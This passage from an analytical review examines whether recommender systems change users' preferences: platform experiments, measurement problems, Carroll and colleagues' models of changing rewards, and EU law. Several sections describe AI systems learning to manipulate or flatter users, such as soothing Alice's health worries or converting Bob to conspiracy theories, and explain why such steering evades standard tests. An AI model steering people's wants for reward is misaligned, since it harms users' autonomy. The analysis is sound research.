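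Researchers took a similar approach on Bluesky, randomly assigning 2,000 users to one of three purpose-built feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). A feed that made toxic posts and the most prolific posters less prominent lowered users' exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. Lower exposure is a change in the feed, so it doesn't by itself show that the users changed.

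Short experiments on simulated platforms have found smaller effects. In experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Liu and colleagues exposed people to filter-bubble recommendations on YouTube, which keep offering material from one political side, and found only limited effects on polarisation. The paper's title restricts this conclusion to short-term exposure. The results are evidence against the idea that a brief run of one-sided recommendations readily changes people's politics, but they can't rule out effects that build up over weeks. Stray and colleagues add that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to the feeds people use every day.

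### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Most of these experiments concern political opinions, whereas a film or music recommender mainly has to predict what people enjoy. Smaller laboratory studies have tested whether recommendations can change people's enjoyment too. In experiments published in 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a television programme's rating, supposedly from a recommender, then had them watch the programme and rate it themselves. Their ratings moved towards the number they had seen.

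Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, ran a similar experiment with music. Thirty people first rated the songs, so the researchers knew which ones each person liked. The participants then used three recommenders that were right 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time. Before each song, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like it. The listener then heard ten seconds of the song and rated it from 1 to 9.

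On average, a "dislike" cue lowered people's ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points, and a "like" cue raised their ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Participants quickly learned to trust the more accurate recommenders more, but in the main analysis, a recommender's accuracy made no difference to how strongly its cues affected ratings. When Cheung and colleagues adjusted for how each song scored with the 50 per cent recommender, "dislike" cues from the most accurate recommender lowered ratings by 0.26 points more than those from the least accurate one. There was no such difference for "like" cues.

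Cheung and colleagues conclude that automated systems directly modify people's value judgements. The cue may have changed how much people enjoyed the music, or only the number they chose, since people who are unsure how to use a nine-point scale tend to follow a suggestion. People gave their ratings right after hearing a ten-second excerpt, so we can tell little from them about whether anyone would have liked the song less a week later.

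Either way, the effect matters for a system that learns from ratings. Suppose a recommender predicts that a listener will give a song 8 when she would have given it 6. If she sees the prediction and answers 7, the error falls from 2 points to 1 even though the prediction is no better. Engineers who retrain the system on her answer will also overestimate how much she liked the song. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, part of the apparent accuracy comes from steering, even if only her use of the scale has changed.

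### Did any system favour content because it changes people?

None of these experiments provides direct evidence that a deployed recommender came to favour certain content because that content changes users. None of them varied how a platform trained its ranker. In the reranking and music experiments, researchers decided what people saw, so the results can't show what a training procedure would have chosen. Gauthier and colleagues tested a company's own algorithm, but they measured what it promoted and how people responded, which doesn't show why it promoted those posts.

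The results on X may have a simpler explanation. An algorithm that favours posts likely to get a reaction will promote political activists if their posts get more reactions, whether or not those posts change anyone's mind. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined this kind of amplification in an earlier randomised experiment comparing Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the changes in attitude may be a by-product of ranking for attention.

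The preferences of a platform's owner could also affect what the platform promotes. Gauthier and colleagues raise this possibility but note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. A deliberate political tilt would be a human decision to influence people, not evidence that the algorithm had learned in training to do so.

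The new follows show how hard the explanations are to separate. If a ranker is rewarded whenever a user follows the account behind a post, it will learn to show posts from accounts that people tend to follow. Each new follow changes what the user sees from then on, so the ranker is rewarded for an action that lastingly changes the user's feed. But the reward is for the follow itself, and would be the same if the user's opinions never changed. To show that the ranker favoured activists because of their influence on opinions, researchers would need evidence that users whose opinions changed engaged more with later posts, and that this extra engagement affected the ranker's training.

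One result from Stray and colleagues suggests that X's ranker was not keeping people on the site for as long as it could. If it had been, changing its selection should have reduced the time they spent there. Across the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This is weak evidence, because it covers only desktop use and X may be aiming at something other than time. A ranker can also do better on its objective by changing people, even if it hasn't found the changes that would help most.

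Company records give some insight into motives, though they concern managers more than algorithms. According to Jackson, Facebook reversed some of its emergency changes to groups after an internal study found that reducing harm greatly slowed the growth of groups. Managers evidently weighed growth against harm. The decision doesn't show that they, or the ranking system, favored growth that came from changing what users wanted.

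Kuaishou comes closer, because it trained its recommender on the long-term value of relationships between users and video authors, which was meant to reward a change in users. However, the published gains don't confirm that users changed.

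## Why changed users are harder to detect than better predictions

The experiments on live platforms couldn't establish why a ranker favoured the posts it did. Even the company often can't answer the simpler question of whether a rise in its figures came from a better model or from changed users. Engineers can check a model's predictions against old logs, but they can't detect a changed user without knowing how she would have behaved under a system she never used.

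### What a score leaves out

Learning and steering can raise the same scores, as they did for the viewer who came to click on nine football clips in ten. Suppose a new ranker lifts an app's click rate from 50 to 55 per cent. The company sees the same 5-point gain whether the ranker matched clips to viewers better without changing anyone, or made viewers keener to click without matching clips any better. The gain could also be the net result of opposite changes, if better matching added 8 points and viewers' fatigue with such similar clips took away 3.

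Engineers infer preferences from choices, but the system decides which options people see, so a change in choices may not reflect a change in preferences. Suppose a viewer picks one clip from each screen, and her chance of picking a given clip is its appeal to her divided by the total appeal of the clips shown. Comedy has an appeal of 3, football 2 and cookery 1. With all three on the screen, she picks football 33 per cent of the time (2/6). If the app drops comedy, she picks football 67 per cent of the time (2/3), though her tastes are the same. She would also pick football 67 per cent of the time with all three on the screen if its appeal to her rose from 2 to 8 (8/12).

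An analyst with a record of every screen could correct for the missing comedy if they knew that this formula held. In practice, nobody knows the formula, and the record omits much of what affects a choice, such as who else is in the room or what the viewer's friends are talking about.

### Where logs and live tests mislead

Old logs contain no reactions to a new policy. Suppose the app has never shown a viewer more than five football clips in a week, and she has clicked on half of them whether she saw one or five. If the app showed her 30 a week, she might grow to like football more and click on 80 per cent, or tire of it and click on 20 per cent. The log is consistent with both outcomes, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help us predict which would happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the broader point that, in general, we can learn nothing from data collected under one model about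 how another would perform after deployment.

A live test shows how users react to a new model's recommendations, which old data can't, but any gain from changing users also improves the model's score. In the earlier football example, the model that predicted a click with probability 0.9 for everyone fails an offline check because its error on old data is 0.41. In an A/B test that ran long enough for the football to change what users click, the same model would rank first with an error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the current model, and the company would record the difference as an improvement in prediction.

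Engineers can't reliably find steering by listing the models that do badly on logs and well on live users, because harmless models can show the same pattern. Suppose the old policy never showed cooking content to young men, many of whom would have enjoyed it. A ranker that offers it to them matches few of the clicks in the log, so it does poorly offline and well online. A steering model can also do well on both tests, for example when it has learned a real difference between groups and its recommendations widen that difference.

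### Slow changes, and changes in a few people

Suppose a new feed raises viewers' click rate on football by a tenth of a percentage point each week, or 5.2 points over a year. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first week's change from a base of 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, engineers would need about 3.9 million independent displays of football clips in each group. A large platform could collect that many, but its engineers might well end the test after a week or two because a difference of a tenth of a point looks harmless.

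Averages also hide changes in small groups. If 2 per cent of viewers become 20 points more likely to click on gambling videos and nobody else changes, the average rises by 0.4 points. If the other 98 per cent become half a point less likely to click, the average falls by 0.09 points, and a company monitoring gambling clicks would see a small improvement. Engineers could check subgroups, but they would have to know which ones. In the chat experiments where 2 per cent of simulated users were vulnerable, the model identified them from details in the conversation that a standard breakdown by age or country would miss.

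The effect on a single person is even harder to detect, because each viewer uses one version of the recommender at a time and nobody can observe how she would have turned out with the other. Experiments can estimate only an average effect for people like her.

### Nobody untouched to compare with

Users' tastes also change for reasons unrelated to recommenders. A viewer who watches more football in a World Cup summer would probably have done so anyway. To measure how much a recommender has changed her preferences, researchers therefore need a baseline, which is how her preferences would have changed without it. An A/B test between two versions of a recommender doesn't provide that baseline, because both groups use one. Suppose the click rate on football rises from 50 to 58 per cent under both versions, and the tournament accounts for 3 of the 8 points. The test would show no difference, although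 each version has increased viewers' interest in football enough to raise the click rate by 5 points.

Some platforms keep a partial baseline. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes the holdout group at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests a day. People in this group receive none of the changes being tested, so the company can compare them with other users to measure the cumulative effect of many changes over a long period. This helps detect slow effects that a single test would miss. But people in a holdout group may still use an earlier version of the ranking, and they read posts by people whom the newer versions have influenced. The comparison can show what has changed since the holdout began, but not what users would be like if the platform had never ranked anything for them.

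### Found demand and created demand

Suppose the app starts to show a viewer cooking clips, and over a month her click rate on them rises from 30% to 45%. Her click rate is roughly the share of those clips that are of a kind she likes, multiplied by how often she clicks on clips of that kind. At first this was 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The log contains only the product of the two numbers, so the rise to 0.45 could mean that the ranker has got better at picking clips of a kind she likes (0.75 × 0.6), or that she now likes those clips more (0.5 × 0.9).

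If a user loves cookery videos a month after an app first shows them to her, the app may have found a taste she already had or given her a new one, and she may not know which. Asking her would help, but mainly if someone asked before she saw any, and people are poor judges of things they have never tried.

The sleep-reminder experiment leaves the same question open. Luo and colleagues attribute the extra viewing to "latent demand", meaning demand that existed before the campaign, but new demand would have produced the same increase in viewing.

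### Giving both groups the same system again

Google's engineers faced a similar problem when they studied whether people were learning to ignore the ads beside search results. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness, and calls a growing readiness to click ads sightedness. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough. If version B shows more ads than version A, the number of clicks changes at once, and the size of that immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. The users' slow adjustment is often much smaller, so even small variations in the immediate effect can hide it. The engineers found it "basically impossible" to correct for these variations by modelling.

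They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. In a pre-period, both groups get version A, so that the engineers can check that the groups behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group gets version B.
3. In a post-period, both groups get the same version again.

Since both groups now have the same system, the engineers attribute any remaining difference to the users. Suppose each group clicked on 2.0 per cent of ads in the pre-period. If the group that had extra ads clicks on 1.8 per cent in the post-period, while the other group still clicks on 2.0 per cent, the difference of 0.2 percentage points measures ads blindness.

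The post-period gives no answer until the treatment has ended. To follow the change as it happened, Google also gave version B each day to a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise had version A. On any given day, the sample and the long-term group both see B, so the engineers attribute a difference between them to what they saw before. (Google sampled browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people, so the engineers call this a cookie-day experiment.)

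In ten experiments that altered the number or ranking of ads, the users' readiness to click approached a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

The eventual change, L, differed between experiments, but its speed, k, was about the same in all of them. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the main cause of the change was the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, judged by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google used this work to justify cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which its engineers say benefited both users and the business.

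These experiments are good evidence that a system can change how its users react, and that the company running it can measure the change. Hohnhold and colleagues support their interpretation with negative controls, which are comparisons where no effect should appear, and by checking that larger doses had larger effects. But the users' beliefs may have changed rather than their preferences. Someone who has clicked on several poor ads learns that ads are seldom worth her time, but she may still want the same things.

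### When the system remembers

The post-period design depends on the system treating the two groups alike after the treatment ends. Running the same software for everyone doesn't ensure this in a personalised feed. Suppose the video app shows one group of viewers a lot of football for a month, then returns everybody to the ordinary ranker, which selects clips based on each viewer's history. The ranker can now use a month of reactions to football to work out which teams and commentators each viewer in the football group likes, so it chooses better clips for them. They might click on 60 per cent of their clips, compared with 50 per cent in the other group, even if nobody's tastes have changed. An engineer using the post-period design would attribute the whole 10-point difference to changes in the users.

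The cookie-day comparison has the same weakness. People who have had version B for months have given the system months of reactions to B, while those who get it for one day see recommendations based on their reactions to A. If B introduces a new kind of video, the system will have data on which long-term users enjoy it but no such data for the one-day users.

Luo and colleagues make the same kind of comparison but attribute the extra viewing after the sleep-reminder campaign to what the recommender had learned, whereas Google's engineers attribute a lasting difference to the users. Each group may be right about its own case, but the comparison alone can't show this, because each interpretation assumes that the other possible cause had no effect.

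### Varying the viewer and the data separately

Engineers could separate the effect of changed users from that of better predictions with a two-by-two experiment that independently varies what viewers see and what the model learns about them. For a month, half of the viewers get the ordinary feed and half get a feed heavy on football. Then everyone gets the same ranking software. Within each half, the software bases its choices for some viewers on records made under the ordinary feed, and for the rest on records made under the football feed. Engineers could then compare click rates across the four groups.

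| What viewers saw for a month | Ranker uses records from the ordinary feed | Ranker uses records from the football feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 50% | 54% |
| Football feed | 53% | 60% |

The post-period design compares only the 50 in the top left with the 60 in the bottom right. The full table shows that a month of football raised clicks by 3 points when the ranker had learned nothing from it. The football records raised clicks by 4 points among viewers who hadn't had the football feed. The remaining 3 points appear only when both changes are present, perhaps because a ranker can make more use of knowing someone's favourite team once she cares about the game. The users' share of the gain therefore has no single correct figure, since it is 3 points if the ranker has the ordinary records and 6 if it has the football records.

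The top right and bottom left cells are hard to create because each viewer leaves records under only one feed. Engineers could pair a viewer with someone in the other half who had a similar history before the experiment, and use that person's records to personalise the viewer's feed. For viewers who had the football feed, engineers could instead use records frozen before the experiment. Both methods are approximate, since the paired viewer is never an exact match and frozen records go out of date. People in these two cells also get worse recommendations during the experiment, which a company may not want.

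Freezing or swapping histories doesn't completely separate the two halves' data either. A ranker usually has one set of learned parameters for all users, so after retraining, the football half's reactions would also affect what the other half is shown. To prevent this, the company would need to run a separate copy of the model for each half, trained only on that half's records.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would not show how the viewers had changed. The 3 to 6 points could reflect a new preference, a new belief or a habit. Subscriptions also complicate the result, because viewers choose them but the system uses them as data. On X, the accounts people followed seem to have prolonged the algorithm's effect after they switched it off, so the result would depend on whether the experimenters left new follows in place. Surveys would help, as would a choice made outside the app, such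 as between a free football ticket and a free cookery class. Repeating these measures several months later could show whether the change had lasted.

Researchers are still developing the statistics for such experiments. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) uses several cohorts of users to analyse tests in which users' behaviour changes as they learn.

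### How much a platform could steer

Measuring how much a platform could influence its users is easier than finding out whether it has changed them. Performative power is the most a firm could influence its users through any action available to it, so the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues use this to estimate performative power from an existing measurement.

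Hardt and colleagues consider swapping the top two items on a page. A platform scores the items and puts the highest first, so a small change to the scores can reverse the top two for every user at once. The effect of the swap on clicks is therefore a lower bound on the platform's power over what people click on. To extend the effect from one user to the whole population, they assume that what one user sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. This assumption is reasonable for search ads but less so for a social feed, where people share what they see.

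In a 2015 study of search advertising, Narayanan and Kalyanam measured how an ad's position affects its clicks. Ads in the top slot are usually better than the ones below, so a simple comparison of click rates would exaggerate the effect of position. They instead compared ads that had only just won the top slot with ads that had only just missed it. Moving an ad from slot 2 to slot 1 raised its clicks from about 233 to about 281 per 10,000 displays, an increase of about 21 per cent.

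In 2024 Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured the performative power of online search engines in an experiment with a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers can use a related method on social media without a platform's help. A browser extension intercepts posts on their way to the participant's browser, scores them by whatever quality the researchers are studying, and reorders them before she sees them. It can also add survey questions to the page. Piccardi and colleagues used this method in their reranking experiment on X, which had 1,256 participants, and have published their code.

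A browser extension can easily move a post down the page or remove it. Moving posts up is harder, because researchers can normally reach only the posts that the platform has selected. If the platform selects for engagement, all of those posts may be engaging ones. An extension also can't change the experience of whole groups of connected users together, so it misses effects that depend on everyone's feed changing.

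Performative power measures how much a company can steer its users, not whether it does. Moving an ad from the second slot to the top one gets it about a fifth more clicks, whether the company orders ads by relevance, by price or at random. The effect could also end as soon as the ad moves back, without any change in what people want. Hardt and colleagues recommend using the measure to flag markets for further investigation.

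The same reasoning can give a lower bound on influence over opinions if the data z(u) are a user's answers to a survey. Gauthier and colleagues found a 7.4-point fall in positive views of Zelensky among people who switched to X's algorithm. If a positive view counts as 1 and any other as 0, and the estimate is right, X's performative power over that answer was at least 0.074 among people who had been using the chronological feed. This is closer to a measure of changed users than a click rate is.

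### Audits with automated accounts

Outside researchers can also study a feed with accounts run by software. The most detailed recent example is *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, by Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026). They ran 68 accounts through US proxy servers, mostly in September 2025, with a further group in January 2026. They assigned each account an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and gave most accounts a stance for or against. Cooking served as a neutral topic for comparison.

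For one day, the software searched for videos on the account's topic and watched those that matched the account's stance. It then spent 9 or 15 days on TikTok's For You page. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video from its description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's interests, the software watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the software skipped it. In a check against 350 videos that people had labelled, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95 per cent of the time and the stance at least 90 per cent.

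Personalisation was much stronger for cooking than for the disputed topics, except US politics. With climate change and vaccines, the feeds moved towards the neutral topic. Accounts interested in US politics got many videos about it, with a gradual drift towards left-leaning ones. Several earlier studies had found a drift to the right, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain their result. In general, TikTok also recommended videos that agreed with the stance an account already had. These results are based on few accounts, with only four for each combination of topic and stance in each of the two main groups.

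An automated account reacts to videos by a fixed rule, so any drift in its feed must come from the platform or the supply of videos. Researchers can use such accounts to study how a system adapts to a user with fixed preferences, but not how people change in response. If a person's feed became more political over the same fortnight, part of the drift might come from her own growing interest, and the audit can't measure how much.

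Researchers could get closer to detecting changes in users by giving an automated account a real viewer's history up to a certain date, then having it respond to recommendations by a fixed rule fitted to her past behaviour. If her own feed later moved further towards football than the automated account's did, her tastes might have changed, or the rule might not have matched her behaviour well from the start.

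### What readers say, see and open

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited records from real users of a mobile news app between January and June 2026, including 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 logged recommendations and 17,512 clicks. Park distinguished between what users said they preferred, what the app logged as recommended to them, and what they opened, because analysts often substitute one for another.

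Users' clicks matched their stated preferences better than chance, but those preferences covered only some of the categories they opened most. Clicks were also only weakly linked to recommendations. The day's logged list included the clicked article in 11.29 per cent of cases, compared with 9.13 per cent expected from that day's pool of candidates. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines, category tabs and notifications. An analyst who attributed a change in clicks to the recommender without other evidence would therefore often be wrong.

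Park also compared how varied the recommendations and the clicks were. The raw comparison is misleading because a reader who receives 60 recommendations and opens five articles can't open articles from more than five categories. Park therefore repeatedly drew a random sample of each user's recommendations, equal in number to her clicks. This narrowed the gap in diversity, but in a core group of 251 users with fuller records, the clicks were still more concentrated than the sampled recommendations. Park measured concentration by adding up the squares of each category's share, which gives 0.5 for a reader who divides her clicks equally between two categories and 1 for one who clicks in only one. On average, concentration was 0.082 higher for clicks.

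Readers concentrated on fewer categories than the logged recommendations covered. That might reflect their own choices, the design of the app or recommendations missing from the log, and Park makes no causal claim. The log doesn't record the order of recommendations and clicks within a day, so it can't show whether a user saw an article recommended before she opened it. A click also doesn't show whether she read the article.

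The audit can't detect preference shifts, even though it includes stated preferences. Users set these when they joined and could edit them later, but the app kept only the current version. A reader who changed her favourite topic from sport to politics in April looks the same as one who chose politics when she joined. If the app had kept dated copies, Park could have checked whether stated preferences tended to follow earlier recommendations. That check would still need a comparison group, since news events can change both recommendations and stated preferences.

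### What outside researchers can obtain

Park's study was an internal audit, and only authorised staff of the platform could open the raw logs. Outside researchers usually have much less access. Piccardi and colleagues point out that even when a platform publishes its ranking code, as X has done, the code depends on closed models that score the posts. Researchers also increasingly lack access to all the posts a platform chooses from when it builds a feed. They can use a browser extension to record what participants see, or study the platform with automated accounts, but neither method shows how the company trained or selected its models.

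The EU's Digital Services Act provides two further routes. As Pecher and colleagues note, it requires platforms to undergo independent audits of their compliance with its rules. Article 40 also allows vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. Their work must concern systemic risks, such as effects on elections or public health. They apply through a national regulator, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Article 40 separately gives eligible researchers access to data already public on the platform.

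In principle, a vetted researcher could use Article 40 to request the results of long A/B tests, the records of a holdout group, or dated copies of the interests a system has inferred about its users, and then look for slow changes that the company had not examined. But Article 40 covers data that a platform holds. It doesn't entitle researchers to assign users to different feeds or to have a ranker retrained without some people's records, so a full two-by-two experiment still needs the company's cooperation.

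Researchers might be able to approximate part of it with a browser extension. The guide by Piccardi and colleagues describes inserting posts from one participant's feed into another's. After a month of different feeds, an extension could show each participant posts the platform had selected for someone in the other group with a similar earlier history. The researchers would need to protect the privacy of the people whose posts they moved. The platform would also continue to learn from each participant's reactions, so the researchers could keep the data separate in what participants saw but not in what the ranker learned.

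## When influence on preferences is wrong, in ethics and in law

An experiment could show that the video app had turned a viewer into a football fan without showing that it had wronged her. She may now enjoy watching football in the evenings, which counts in the app's favour. But six months ago she wanted to spend those evenings learning to cook, and by that preference she has lost something. The app changed her preferences as well as how she spends her evenings, so whether it served her well can depend on whether we judge by her earlier preferences or her later ones.

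Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She would be truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

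### Decision processes with changing rewards

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one reward function scores every outcome. Kasirzadeh and Evans could treat it as fixed because a click earns the platform the same point whoever makes it. Carroll and colleagues use reward to represent how the person herself rates what happens, and that can change. Their model adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action a can change both the outside state s and the person:

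T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Their simplest example has two cognitive states. At each step, a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His natural self values each exposure at −100, and his believing self values it at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0 and Bob starts in his natural state, ten steps have these totals:

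| Preferences used to judge | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | −1,000 | 0 |
| Those he has at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Those he ends with | 1,000 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. A recommender that learns by reinforcement from clicks resembles the middle row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. If each step is judged by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third step.

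They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has one of two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, changing the person becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

We can't tell from the figures which row is right. If they described a child who hates piano practice but comes to like it after a few lessons, many people would favour the bottom row. Carroll and colleagues also point out that describing the same mathematics with a different story can reverse our intuitions.

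### Eight objectives and their faults

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Value by the preferences held at each moment | Can reward turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final | Value by the last preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Value by the first preferences | Can lock them in, or leave the later person unhappy |
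| Natural shifts | Value by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time value, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Value of the current step alone | Can still reward influence, and makes systems less capable |
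| Privileged | Value by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | An efficient policy that is no worse than inaction by any possible preferences | Often allows only inaction |

Developers usually train chat assistants on people's ratings. This resembles the final objective, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Flattery can succeed under that objective for the same reason that converting Bob does.

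Judging by initial preferences fails in two ways, though it looks safer. First, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing them to him, and to win him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second failure with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points a step by his new preferences.

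Two of the objectives are too cautious to be very useful. Constrained real-time reward rules out any change the system might cause, including changes that a tutor or therapist would aim for. Unambiguous desirability allows influence only if every version of the person accepts the result. Bob's natural self rates any exposure as worse than none, so under this objective the system can do nothing. The other six can all permit questionable influence. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive objective exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

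### Four tests and their hard cases

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. This is hard to apply to a ranker that has only learned that people with a certain history click on betting clips after midnight. Nothing in the model marks this as a weakness, and the engineers may never have noticed it. If manipulation requires someone who aims to exploit, nobody has manipulated these users. A definition based on effects would cover this case, and it seems better suited to software, because otherwise a company could escape blame by not checking what its ranker had learned. But hidden influence can also do good. Few people would object if a feed quietly moved despairing videos down the list for a viewer who watches whatever comes first, even though this takes advantage of her passivity.

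Brown's account of authenticity suggests a different test, based on whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection. He uses "volitional alignment" to mean acting on desires that we reflectively endorse. A user who keeps watching gossip while wishing she didn't lacks it, however long she watches. But Brown also accepts that we form our second-order desires over a lifetime, often with help. He imagines a frustrated lawyer who realizes that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the law. She endorses the change that the question brought about. Bob also endorses how he has changed, because the conspiracy theories have altered the views with which he reflects. Endorsement afterwards therefore can't be enough to justify an influence, but requiring it beforehand might have ruled out the colleague's question.

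Brown's other dimension of authenticity, self-understanding, helps a little here. He argues that recommendations are most useful when we know why someone made them, and he favours recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations. A viewer who learns that the app offers her gossip because she once lingered on a clip for twelve seconds needn't conclude that she cares about gossip.

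Asking people what they endorse can influence their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, though the odds were the same.

Measuring influence against a baseline avoids relying on the changed person's opinion. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from the way preferences would develop if the system did nothing. By that definition, an app that helped a teenager avoid an eating disorder she would otherwise have developed would be influencing her, while one that left her alone would not. A feed also has no obvious way to do nothing, since even a chronological list on X has its own mix of authors and opinions. Some training methods penalise departures from the baseline. Such a departure is evidence of influence, but it is little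 help in judging whether the influence was wrong.

The remaining test limits how far or how fast a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as controlling how preferences develop, and they want AI's influence on that development to be limited to prevent manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. These layers suggest tighter limits on some changes than on others, since making someone want to watch football tonight matters less than changing what she thinks she owes her family.

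Their opening example shows how hard it would be to set a limit on how fast a recommender may change preferences. They write that YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend, which is fast but may be harmless. A limit strict enough to prevent that would still allow a feed to shift someone's politics imperceptibly each week for five years. A cap on total change would rule out that feed, but it would also rule out a good education.

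### Teaching and other media

Defenders of recommenders can reply that everything people read, watch or study changes what they want. Kanwal and Tran note that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desire through habit, and that public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. Brown points out that friends, guidebooks and parents recommended things long before software did, and that their recommendations helped make us who we are.

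This reply defeats any general rule against influence, but it is a weaker defense of a system rewarded for engagement. A teacher has a stated aim that parents and inspectors can judge, and her pay doesn't rise each time a pupil comes back, whereas a ranker's score rises when a viewer returns, whether or not the change in her preferences was good for her. Newspapers and television also make money from attention, but an editor prints one front page that any critic can read, while a feed adapts privately to each person, like the hypernudges that Yeung describes. These are differences of degree, but they justify looking closely at how a system earns its reward, which is a narrower demand than protecting people from all influence.

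### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits a manipulative AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
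3. Someone consequently takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a regulator needn't prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to require intent, but the European Commission, in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, interprets it broadly enough to cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

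The Article would still not cover the football app, because becoming a fan is not a significant harm. An app that gave viewers a taste for betting might well cause such harm, but a regulator would also have to show that it impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Someone who has come to love betting may be fully informed when she bets. Article 5 protects decisions, so it allows a training objective that rewards changing people's wants until that objective leads to a harmful decision of the prohibited kind. The third condition is also a baseline test, so proving it would require the kind of comparison that outsiders can seldom make.

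### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates platforms whether or not they use AI. Five of its rules affect recommenders. Two of those rules apply only to very large platforms, which must also give vetted researchers access to data.

| Article | Who must comply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely |
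| 27 | Online platforms | Terms that explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them |
| 28 | Platforms open to minors | Proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Regular assessment of systemic risks, and reasonable measures to reduce them |
| 38 | Very large platforms | At least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling |

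Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies more clearly to a hidden cancel button than to a ranker's choice of clips, and it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 27 requires disclosure, so a platform can state openly that it ranks by watch time and keep doing so. Article 38 lets users choose a feed that isn't based on their profile, but a list of the country's most-watched clips would qualify. On X, switching the algorithm off also didn't reverse the effects it had apparently had on people's opinions.

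Article 28 is broad, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it in July 2025. The suggested measures include adapting recommender systems to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026).

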